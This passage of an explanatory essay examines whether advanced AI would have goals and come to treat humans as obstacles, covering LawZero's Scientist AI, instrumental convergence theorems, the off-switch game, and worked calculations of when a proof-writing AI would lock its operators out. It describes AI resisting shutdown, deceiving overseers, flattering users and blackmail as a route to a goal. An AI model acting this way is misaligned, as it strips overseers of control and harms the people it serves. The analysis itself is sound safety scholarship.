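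Häggström argues that an intelligent Go machine would not accept false statements, and that whether "killing all humans is bad" is true depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement may be false. If it means "causes more suffering than pleasure", the machine can accept the statement as true and carry on, because suffering has no bearing on Go.

Häggström then points out that his own argument assumes a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to show. If there were an objective morality, and any sufficiently intelligent being could discover it and would then feel bound to act on it, the machine would give up its goal of making paperclips. All three conditions are controversial, and he doubts that they all hold, but he doesn't claim to have refuted them. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing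 it.

Even if they all hold, people might not be safe. If the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a machine that follows it might convert human brains, along with everything else, into matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. The Oxford University Press post raises a similar worry about a superintelligence that discovers a cosmic purpose in which humans play no part.

If Hume was right, no amount of knowledge would give a machine a goal, so there is more reason to hope that a purely factual reasoner would be harmless. But if enough knowledge does supply values, a machine that began with no goals would acquire some as it learned, and we couldn't be sure that they would favour us.

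### An attempt to build a reasoner without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to try to build such a machine, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI. Their 2025 proposal describes a system that generates theories to explain its data and uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They propose using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

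Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, also at LawZero, argue that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), each of which is a matter of degree. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a reasoner might work. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given its data and starting assumptions. Before training, another process sorts the data so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. If a blogger writes that a vaccine causes hair loss, the data record only that the blogger wrote this. The claim that the vaccine causes hair loss is a separate statement, and the Predictor assigns it a probability. Similarly, the Predictor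 treats a story in which a robot vows never to let anyone switch it off as evidence about what people write, and does not adopt the vow itself.

Engineers must also keep the effects of the Predictor's answers out of its training. They can train it to fit a fixed set of data, but they must not reward it for answers that pleased a user or led to a good result. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training and the resulting Predictor "disinterested", since it has no stake in what its predictions cause.

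As of 2026, Scientist AI is a research programme based on a theory. Bengio and colleagues list what the sorting process must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments have committed 300 million Canadian dollars to the next phase, which includes computing infrastructure. There are three objections to the claim that the design would keep goals out.

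### When a forecast changes the outcome

A prediction can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a 95% chance if the forecast is high, because customers would then rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both be accurate once published, and the facts give no reason to choose one over the other.

Ordinary training might still favour a system that makes the world easier to predict, even if nobody intended it. If we measure error by the square of the gap between the forecast and what happens, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0, the 20% forecast has an average error of 0.16 and the 95% forecast about 0.05. Engineers who kept whichever version had the smaller errors after release would tend to keep the one that caused bank runs.

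Consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of selection. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. But such a forecast may be wrong about the world in which people read it. In the 2026 design, the Predictor can estimate what would follow from publishing each forecast, and separate code chooses between 20% and 95% using explicit rules that people can inspect.

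This seems a good answer to the objection. But the Predictor could not have supplied the preference for a sound bank over a failed one. Under this design, someone has to write that goal into those rules, where people can see it.

### When someone connects the predictor to a system that acts

A short program could turn a good predictor into an agent. It would list the possible actions, query the Predictor for the probability that each one brings about what the user wants, carry out the one with the highest probability, and repeat. This is a simple version of Ramsey's rule, with credences from the Predictor and values from the user.

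As an extreme case, Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that can calculate the probable course of events. He pairs it with an obedient agent inside the universe that has a goal. The supercomputer only gives advice, but together they make what he calls an "ultimate agent".

A pair like this could make threat judgements too. Suppose a company uses the Predictor to plan a chemical plant, and its program queries the Predictor for the probability that the neighbours will block the project. The Predictor returns 0.6, as it would for anybody. The program treats this as a forecast about an obstacle, and its next query might be which action would lower the probability most. The system containing the Predictor then has a reason to compete with the neighbours, even though the Predictor itself still has none.

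Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. They do propose a guardrail that withholds an answer when the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the same idea could restrain an agent. If the agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and another layer of the system allows the installation only if they fall within fixed safety limits. This could make an agent much safer, as long as whoever runs it leaves the guardrail switched on.

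### When training produces a goal anyway

The remaining worry is that a goal might form inside the Predictor even though nobody rewarded it for having one. To predict people well, it has to represent their goals, including selfish and deceitful ones. It can represent a goal without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, but training might lead it to adopt some of the goals it represents.

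Bengio and colleagues answer with an argument about probability. They consider harms that would take many coordinated errors. To help such a plan along, the Predictor would have to call one dangerous step after another safe, keep its answers consistent with each other, and do this across many queries. They prove that, under their assumptions,

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

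R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of possible Predictors that fit the training data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The formula is only as reassuring as the values of R and C. The case for a small R is strong if errors are accidental. If a plan needed 20 false reassurances, and each had an independent chance of one in ten, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰. But a Predictor with a hidden goal would not make its errors independently, because the goal would produce all 20. The risk therefore depends largely on how rare such Predictors are and on whether training happens to favour them, which C measures. According to the paper, C is probably small because nothing in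 the training rewards harmful consequences. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it.

The design also requires the Predictor to give reasons for its more careful answers in ordinary language, so that people can look for signs of a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might contain beliefs it can't express this way. Their guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors.

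Even so, the proposal is the most developed answer to the claim that a superintelligence must have goals of its own. It gives a clear reason why a system could become better at predicting without developing goals. Nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of today's largest models.

### Where present agents get their goals

Companies do not train their current agents this way. An agent's most obvious goals come from instructions. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, its choices for the next few minutes tend to bring about a cheap flight, so it has a goal in the sense that matters here. It may not have had that goal before the request or keep it afterwards.

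Training adds longer-lasting tendencies. Language models begin by learning to continue human writing, which is full of people who want to survive, win arguments and get their own way. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a model imitating such writing picks up some of those drives. Developers then reward the model for answers that human judges prefer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of what it writes. One familiar result is flattery, such as when a model praises a bad business plan because praise earned rewards during training.

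Bengio and colleagues describe two other ways that rewards can produce the wrong goal. The developers may specify the goal badly, so that the system does what they specified but not what they intended. Or they may specify it well, but the system may learn a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. Suppose that engineers train a robot to return to its depot in a town where the depot is always next to the tallest building. The robot returns every time, and only when the engineers move it to another town do they discover that it had learned to head for the tallest building.

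All of these goals come from outside the system, as Jebari and Lundborg said they must. None of them requires a calculator to spontaneously develop a desire for power, which sceptics rightly find implausible. Jebari and Lundborg also conclude that people can monitor and limit the creation of general agents, because somebody has to create them. But an outside influence can give a machine a goal that nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio writes that AI agents had in recent months coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

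## How could a goal and true beliefs turn humans into an obstacle?

Once a system has a goal, its beliefs determine what else it has reason to pursue. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that this makes even harmless-sounding goals dangerous. His first example was a chess-playing robot. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his prediction that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro called such behaviors "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

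In 2012 Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He named five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He therefore expected many intelligent agents to pursue them, including agents whose final goals we know nothing about.

### The beliefs in the argument

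Applied to humans, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system has a goal that it has not finished achieving.
2. It will achieve less if it stops running or its goal changes.
3. Humans can switch it off or change its goal, and they may do so.
4. It could achieve more with more resources, the supply is limited, and humans use some of it.
5. It does whatever it predicts will best achieve its goal.
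6. So it has a reason to stop humans from interfering, and a reason to take what they use.

The system must have beliefs that match steps 2, 3 and 4, because a fact that it doesn't represent can't influence its plans. A program that writes proofs but has no information about its own hardware could not choose a plan in order to keep that hardware running. If it knew about the hardware but not that people can unplug it, it might guard against power cuts and ignore people. If it also knew that people can unplug it, but believed there was electricity to spare, it would have no reason to take anyone else's supply.

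Bostrom's account of the danger depends on what the machine believes. He imagines a machine that calculates digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as that is the best way to get more digits. He writes that its behaviour would turn "sinister" if it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, even though its goal would be the same as before.

Step 6 gives the system only a reason, which other reasons may outweigh. If software has an exact copy of itself running elsewhere, it loses little when someone deletes the original, so Bostrom thinks such an agent may care more about keeping its goal than about surviving. Better thinking isn't always worth the resources it uses, either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock to live on, then digests part of its own brain. An agent that lacks cheap technology, or has rivals as powerful as itself,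 may also gain little by trying to collect more resources.

### When would a proof-writing machine turn against its operators?

A small calculation shows how beliefs can decide the matter. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish mathematical proofs. If people leave it alone this year, it will finish 100. If they redirect it to other work, it will finish only 10. Let p be its credence that they will redirect it. If it works openly and lets people do as they like, it can expect to finish

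100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p proofs.

It could instead try to remove human influence, for example by locking its operators out of the servers. Preparing for this would take as long as 5 proofs, so it would finish 95 if the attempt succeeded. It estimates a 0.9 chance of success, and if it fails, people shut it down and it finishes none. It therefore expects to finish 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 proofs if it makes the attempt.

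The two options are equally good when 100 − 90p equals 85.5, or when p is about 0.161. Below that credence the system works openly, and above it the system tries to lock people out. If it put its chance of success at only 0.7, the attempt would be worth 66.5 proofs and the threshold would rise to about 0.372.

| Credence that people will redirect it | Proofs expected from working openly | Best option if the chance of success is 0.9 (85.5 proofs) | Best option if the chance of success is 0.7 (66.5 proofs) |
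|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91 | Work openly | Work openly |
| 0.25 | 77.5 | Remove human influence | Work openly |
| 0.40 | 64 | Remove human influence | Remove human influence |

In the earlier example, notice of a project review raised a system's credence from 0.10 to 0.25. The same notice would be enough to change this system's choice, without changing its goal or any attitude it had toward the operators. As in the gardener's calculation about the slugs, no number represents dislike.

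Capability matters as much as belief. If the attempt has a probability q of success, the system would make it only when its credence in redirection exceeded (100 − 95q)/90. That threshold is about 0.06 for a system certain to succeed. A system whose chance of success was below about 0.105 would never make the attempt, even if it were sure that people would redirect it, because a guaranteed 10 proofs would be better than so small a chance of 95.

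The system acts on its estimate of q, which may be wrong. If it put its chance of success at 0.9 when the true figure was 0.3, it might make an attempt worth only 28.5 proofs. True beliefs make a system better at choosing which conflicts to start, but it can also start one because of a false belief.

Its operators could change the outcome by changing how many proofs the system would still finish after they redirected it. If it would finish 90, working openly would always be worth at least 90, so an attempt with a 0.9 chance of success, worth 85.5, would not be worthwhile however likely redirection was. The example also leaves out milder responses, such as explaining why the proofs matter, which might be better than either option.

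Clark describes human power to override a machine as a discount on its goal, equal to 90p in the example. He argues that this discount applies to any goal that doesn't itself depend on human welfare, wherever human intervention would on average set the goal back. But he assumes that the machine treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect people to correct its mistakes. If the operators redirected the system only when it had reached a dead end, they would raise its output from 0 proofs to 10, and it would have a reason to keep them in charge.

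### A universe made of bits

The proofs example has only one goal and two options. To see whether the argument holds more generally, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe with several regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total value. It can use resources gained in one region to act in another.

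They then ask what happens in a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's total, such as the one where humans live. You might expect the agent to leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy interferes with the region if two conditions hold:

- The agent can extract resources there in a way that pays for itself, as solar panels eventually repay the energy it took to make them.
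- Those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could do without any from the region.

If only the first condition holds, and the extraction doesn't use anything the agent needs elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy still involves interfering. The agent would then neither gain nor lose by interfering.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into X, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains 0000, and is indifferent to the human region, which contains 1011. Its best strategy is to burn all four human bits, leaving XXXX, and use the energy to turn its own region into 1111.

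An agent that cares a little about the human region may still interfere with it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that it will if what it gains elsewhere exceeds the most that the state of that region could matter to it. Similarly, in the proofs example, if the system counted any attempt to remove human influence as a loss of 20 proofs, the attempt would be worth 65.5 proofs and the threshold would rise from 0.161 to about 0.383. Only a penalty of more than 75.5 proofs would rule out the attempt at every credence.

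An agent that cares a lot about the region where humans live can be a problem too. In the toy universe, an agent that wants 1s in the human region will turn every 0 there into a 1 or burn it, with at most one exception. If the people there liked a pattern with two 0s, such as 1001, they would lose it.

In the model, a powerful machine would not leave us alone just because the universe has plenty of resources, or cooperate just because trade is profitable, although some critics have argued that it would. An agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt still gains by also collecting it on Earth, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this unlikely, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The agent trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would, which may well be the case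 for a machine no stronger than humanity as a whole.

The theorems support inferring an agent's actions from its goals and the facts. They reveal little about the role of belief, because the model assumes that the agent knows everything relevant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that assuming a system can find the best strategy is "tantamount to assuming that the system is more or less omniscient". They expect a sufficiently powerful real system to strip a region of resources if it could work out how, but we can't use their model to predict when a system with limited knowledge would start. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes the agent's own "death" awkward to include.

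### Why shutdown is rarely the best option

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown more directly. Its agent moves between states in a Markov decision process, the kind of simplified world that Richens and colleagues also used. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

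Imagine a robot at a fork. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it can settle in room A, B or C. Its only goal is to reach the outcome with the highest reward. If we assign four different rewards to the four outcomes at random, shutdown gets the highest one a quarter of the time, so the robot does best by turning right in the other three-quarters of cases.

Turner and colleagues' proof relies on this kind of symmetry. If shutdown has the best card in a deal, swapping that card with room A's creates a new deal in which the robot should turn right. Each deal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at least half of all deals favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that more symmetries strengthen the result. In one small example, they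 raise the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters. The paper adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the 2019 results as two theorems. Under the first, an agent has at least as much power in one state as in another, for most reward functions, if the futures open to it in the first state include a copy of those open to it in the second. "Power" here means roughly how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have. Under the second, it tends to be optimal to choose the action that keeps more options open, provided that no third action leads to the same places, such as entering the rooms in the example by a back door.

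These theorems concern what is best for the agent, and don't show that training will produce an agent that does it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". But an optimal policy is perfectly suited to its environment, as if the agent already knew where every corridor leads. A real robot that had never learned that turning left shuts it down might turn left half the time.

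Nothing in the robot's world represents a person, and turning right keeps the robot on without harming anyone. To derive a conflict with humans from these theorems, we also have to assume that people want to switch the robot off and that it can keep its options open only by making them worse off.

The word "most" can also mislead, because it treats reward functions as if they were picked at random, when engineers choose rewards for a purpose. If they give shutdown the highest reward whenever someone presses a button, the robot will turn left when they press it, however many other reward functions are possible. Clark describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that is closer to practice. They consider only goals that fit how an agent behaved in training, and argue that an agent that learned one of these would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result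 is also mathematical, and they assume that the agent has learned such a goal.

### What is useful may not be worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Convergence?* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the effort to him and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine might benefit from more resources and still have no reason to pursue them.

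The proofs example supports his point. If the system assigns redirection a probability of 0.10, guaranteed freedom from interference would raise its expected output from 91 proofs to 100. But trying to win that freedom would lower its expected output from 91 to 85.5.

Some people reply that almost any action would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say which actions would have small drawbacks for a machine without assuming something about what it wants. I think this is only partly right. Whatever a machine wants, it loses less through failure if its attempts succeed 99% of the time than if they succeed half the time. But cleverness doesn't make every drawback small. If a machine's goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, every minute it spends improving itself delays the milk.

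Bostrom's argument needs the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin raises a related objection to this claim in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Some philosophers say that promoting a goal means making the world fit it more closely, and others say that it means making the goal more likely to come about. Sharadin argues that neither account supports Bostrom's claim. On the second account, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails either the chair of the department or the dean, but the president would reject him. Emailing the chair makes the job more likely compared with emailing the president, but not compared with emailing the dean.

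An argument can sound more frightening than it is because of the comparison it uses. Sharadin imagines a man named Brett who, whatever his goals, would do better to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison. Brett therefore has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, but that should worry us only if those are his only choices.

According to Sharadin, the argument about resources has the same problem. Almost any goal is more likely to be achieved with extreme resources than with none, but machines will rarely face that choice. The dangerous claim would be that extreme resources make almost any goal more likely to be achieved than *moderate* ones do, and he thinks this is false. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars will not help him any more than one dollar.

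Bostrom had partly anticipated this. In a footnote, he considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would make success slightly more certain, so the machine might never stop. But this holds only if checking doesn't conflict with any other part of the goal. If the goal included finishing by noon, or using no more than a kilo of wire, the machine would soon have a reason to stop.

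So Sharadin is right that the argument needs a comparison, and the proofs example includes an explicit one. The system has a reason to remove human influence, rather than work openly, only if its credence exceeds the threshold. The danger remains even with the comparison, but it depends on the goal, the alternatives and what the system believes about each.

### How many goals lead to conflict?

Gallow's main results are about goals. He grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires, but supposes that we know nothing about them. He therefore treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, with no outcome more likely to appeal to her than any other, and asks which choices she would probably make if she were perfectly rational.

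For any two options in a one-off decision, he proves that Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is true even if one option is to wipe out humanity and the other is to take up gardening. With three or more options, each still has some minimum chance of being her favourite, which is at least 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. But he also finds three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are more certain.
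- In many simple decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- In a series of decisions, she is more likely to make choices that give her more choices later.

The bias towards later choices can be strong. Suppose Sia can take only one of ten prizes, with a different one on offer each day. If she chooses a complete plan in advance and each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten, because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

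Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. He imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing her, but if she survives, she can choose again. If her desires were random, she would tend to play roulette, because more plans begin that way. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but doesn't make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligence.

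The roulette example depends on Sia having no further choices after she takes the safe option. Outside the game, a machine that stays on usually has more choices ahead of it than one that shuts down, so the same bias would normally favour survival. Gallow could accept this, since he says only that whether Sia protects herself depends on the details of her decision.

A commenter on Gallow's draft raised a more serious problem. Suppose nearly all of the best plans begin by improving technology, because better tools let Sia change the world more. Any two plans could still be equally likely to appeal to her, but we should expect her to start by improving technology, just as we expect her to wait on the first day of the prize game. The commenter argued that instrumental convergence was always a claim about such first steps.

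Gallow replied that two biases would work against each other here. More plans may begin with better technology, but their results may also be less predictable, which would make them less attractive. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that we could set up a case with fully predictable results and the same number of choices on every path, so that neither bias would apply. I expect the reader would be right in such a case, but it is uncertain how closely the real world resembles it.

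Clark's argument does not rely on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, a shutdown before then sets it back, no matter what share of possible goals take time. He concedes to Gallow that his argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. It shows that p lowers the expected number of proofs, but not whether the drop is large enough to make the system act.

Gallow mentions that training may well make some desires much more likely than others, but he sets this aside. How training shapes desires seems to me the most important question about goals, because nobody will build an AI by drawing its desires at random. Conflict could be less likely than his figures suggest if engineers train for modest tasks with clear end points, or more likely if they train agents to earn as much money or make as many discoveries as possible, since more resources and time almost always help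 with goals like these.

Clark argues that even a machine whose goal was human welfare could have a reason to stop people from overruling it, though it would have no reason to destroy humanity. If ten officials could switch off a system that served eight billion people, the harm of deceiving all ten would hardly affect total welfare.

### Would a machine with many values be safer?

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that it is unrealistic to picture a machine with one overriding goal. He traces values to the needs of living things. An animal that can't find water dies, so evolution has given animals a drive to stay alive, along with many separate mechanisms that guide them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These mechanisms often conflict, as when a hungry person on a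 diet sees a cake, and no single number determines what to do.

He contrasts this with large language models. If the power fails at a data centre, the staff work to restore it while the model does nothing. The model's goals come from its users. Heylighen claims, citing Boudry and Friederich (2025), that nothing in the pressures or learning methods that shape AI would give it a desire for power. If anything, he says, developers select for the opposite, because they want systems that please their users.

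This objection to the goals in the argument works well against the idea that a machine would seek power for its own sake, but Omohundro and Bostrom didn't assume that. The system in the proofs example has no desire for power or survival. It tries to lock out its operators only because they might stop it from finishing proofs, a task a user could have given it.

Heylighen replies that a language model doesn't pursue any goal so single-mindedly. It has absorbed the values of the people whose writing it learned from, and it chooses each step because the step is plausible in context. If someone asks it to design an efficient paperclip factory, he argues, it will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models, since they learn knowledge and values together.

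He is probably right about the flesh, but other steps towards a goal are much less outlandish. Human writing contains plenty of people who hide their plans from a boss or refuse to hand over the keys, so these may be plausible continuations. In Heylighen's own example, an AI tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with. He expects developers to prevent such behaviour with guardrails, meaning training that teaches the AI to refuse. But the example has the same form as Omohundro's argument. The user supplies a harmless goal, the AI believes that the boss stands in the way, and blackmail would remove that obstacle.

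Having many values is safer than having one only if some of them count against harming people. A system that valued proofs, elegant notation and fast computers would have three reasons to keep running and none to spare its operators. If it also valued honesty or its operators' consent, that would act like the penalty of 20 proofs, which might or might not be large enough to protect them. People have many values, yet history, as Heylighen says, is full of wars and coups. He blames a competitive instinct that AI lacks. That may be true, but then the lack of that instinct protects us, rather than the number of values.

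### Could a machine know enough to act on the argument?

Heylighen also objects that no computer could examine every possible plan to find the one that produces the most paperclips. He calls this the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. This is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess.

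He applies it to the goal of removing obstacles. A paperclip maker would have to consider every human being, along with hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, sunspots and nesting birds. It would need a plan for each one and have to check how the plans affected each other. Replacing wood with metal, for instance, prevents termite damage but allows rust. No amount of intelligence would be enough to plan for them all.

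This is a good objection to the omniscient agent of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, but it is much weaker against an agent that only has to do well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though it couldn't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. Heylighen accepts that heuristics, or rules of thumb, let a system ignore most possibilities, though he thinks they work only for particular kinds of problem. But people deal with obstacles every day without a complete list of them. A shopkeeper locks the door at night because burglars are a likely problem, without first planning for unlikely ones such as meteorites. The proofs system likewise needs only to notice that its operators might redirect it and to compare a few responses.

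Heylighen adds that extra intelligence helps less and less in predicting societies, markets and individual people, because much of what they do depends on chance and on facts that nobody has recorded. If he is right, this could protect us, because a plan to remove human influence depends on predicting how people will respond. Even if the proofs system put the chance of redirection at 50%, working openly would be worth 55 proofs, and trying to remove human influence would be worthwhile only if the chance of success was above about 0.58. A system that knew how unpredictable its operators were might never be that confident, but one that overestimated how well it understood them might try anyway.

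## What would a machine have to believe about humans to judge them dangerous?

A machine can compete with people without believing anything about their minds. When a vaccine store and a hospital draw on the same grid in a heatwave, the machine that runs the store can reserve power by tracking how much electricity is left. It would do the same if a cloud over a solar farm had caused the shortage. To judge the hospital a threat, the machine would also have to believe that the hospital's managers could get the store's power cut off, that they may well do so, and that the vaccines would then spoil.

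Records alone could support some of these beliefs. If grid operators cut power to cold stores in four of the last ten heatwaves, the machine could put the chance of a cut in the next heatwave at 0.4 without knowing why they did it. But that estimate will go wrong if people respond to what the machine does. If it starts hoarding power, the managers may notice and complain. To foresee this, the machine must represent what they know and want.

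Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use the term "strategic reasoning" for the ability to anticipate other agents' decisions and allow for them in one's own plans. An AI without this ability would not foresee that people have reasons to shut it down, so they might easily succeed. Strategic reasoning includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Psychologists test this with stories. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cabinet and goes out, and someone moves it to a blue one. Anyone who expects Maxi to look in the green cabinet understands that he now has a false belief about where the chocolate is.

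Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most theory-of-mind tests. But success on tests that use short stories may not carry over to real operators. Suzgun and colleagues found that models often lost track of a user's false beliefs. A machine with a more reliable theory of mind could work out that operators who haven't read its logs won't act on them.

A machine could correctly predict that people will switch it off and still not judge them a threat. Its judgment also depends on how it thinks their decision would affect its goal.

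### A machine that gains by letting people decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that the human can switch it off if she chooses.

Suppose the robot is clearing an attic and finds a box of old papers. It estimates a 0.6 chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that they are letters she treasures, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Throwing them out without asking has an expected value of −2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks and she always knows what she wants, she will let it throw out unwanted papers but stop it from throwing out treasured letters,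 so asking has an expected value of 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0).

The robot therefore does best by letting the human keep control of the off-switch. If she uses it, she prevents an action that would be a mistake by the robot's own standard.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the human chooses perfectly. The advantage of asking over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases (here 6) and the expected harm from the bad ones (here 8). Both are above zero as long as the robot thinks each case is possible, so even a robot that was 99% sure about the papers would have some reason to ask.

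People make mistakes, however. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever case she is in, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This reaches zero when e is about 0.43. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better to switch itself off.

A more confident robot would act without asking her instead. If it put the chance that she wants the papers gone at 0.9, acting at once would be worth 7 and asking would be worth 9 − 11e, so it would stop asking once it thought she erred more than about 18% of the time. A robot that was certain would defer only to someone who never erred. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

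A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever it believes and however people err.

Engineers can't solve the problem just by making a robot extremely unsure of what its owner wants, because a robot with no idea can't pick out anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their robot can learn about its owner's wishes only from her decision whether to switch it off. If it had other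 sources, it might disable the off switch, read her diary to find out what she wanted, and then decide for itself.

### When the machine has a goal of its own

The attic robot defers because it can learn something about its own goal from its owner's decision. A machine whose goal is to finish mathematical proofs would learn from her decision what she wants, which may have nothing to do with proofs. Suppose an action would yield 10 extra proofs, and people, deciding for reasons unrelated to proofs, would allow it with a probability of 0.7. The machine then expects 7 extra proofs if it asks first and 10 if it acts without asking.

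Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the human's choice carries no information about what the machine is trying to achieve, the machine gains nothing by asking rather than taking the better of its other two options, acting without asking or switching itself off. For such a machine, the off-switch is like a random event that might stop it at any moment.

Being stopped by people may be worse for the machine than being stopped by lightning. If people are more likely to object to the plans that would produce the most proofs, because those plans use the most electricity, they will stop the machine just when it has most to gain. Being unsure about its goal doesn't help in this case, because the machine could be very unsure which proofs count and still learn nothing about that from people who want their electricity back.

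A partial exception arises when people know facts that the machine doesn't. If an engineer stops a job because a server is about to fail, a machine whose only goal is to produce proofs has good reason to let her. But that reason depends on her knowledge of servers, so the machine would have no reason to give way if she wanted the server for something else.

The attic robot and the proof machine could therefore hold the same beliefs about what people can and will do. Only the proof machine would judge people a threat, because only it predicts that their decision will set back its goal.

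### Why perfect knowledge does not guarantee peace

Two sides with conflicting goals might still avoid a fight if they understood each other well, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose people and a machine each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resource in dispute. Each can expect 40% of the resource from fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

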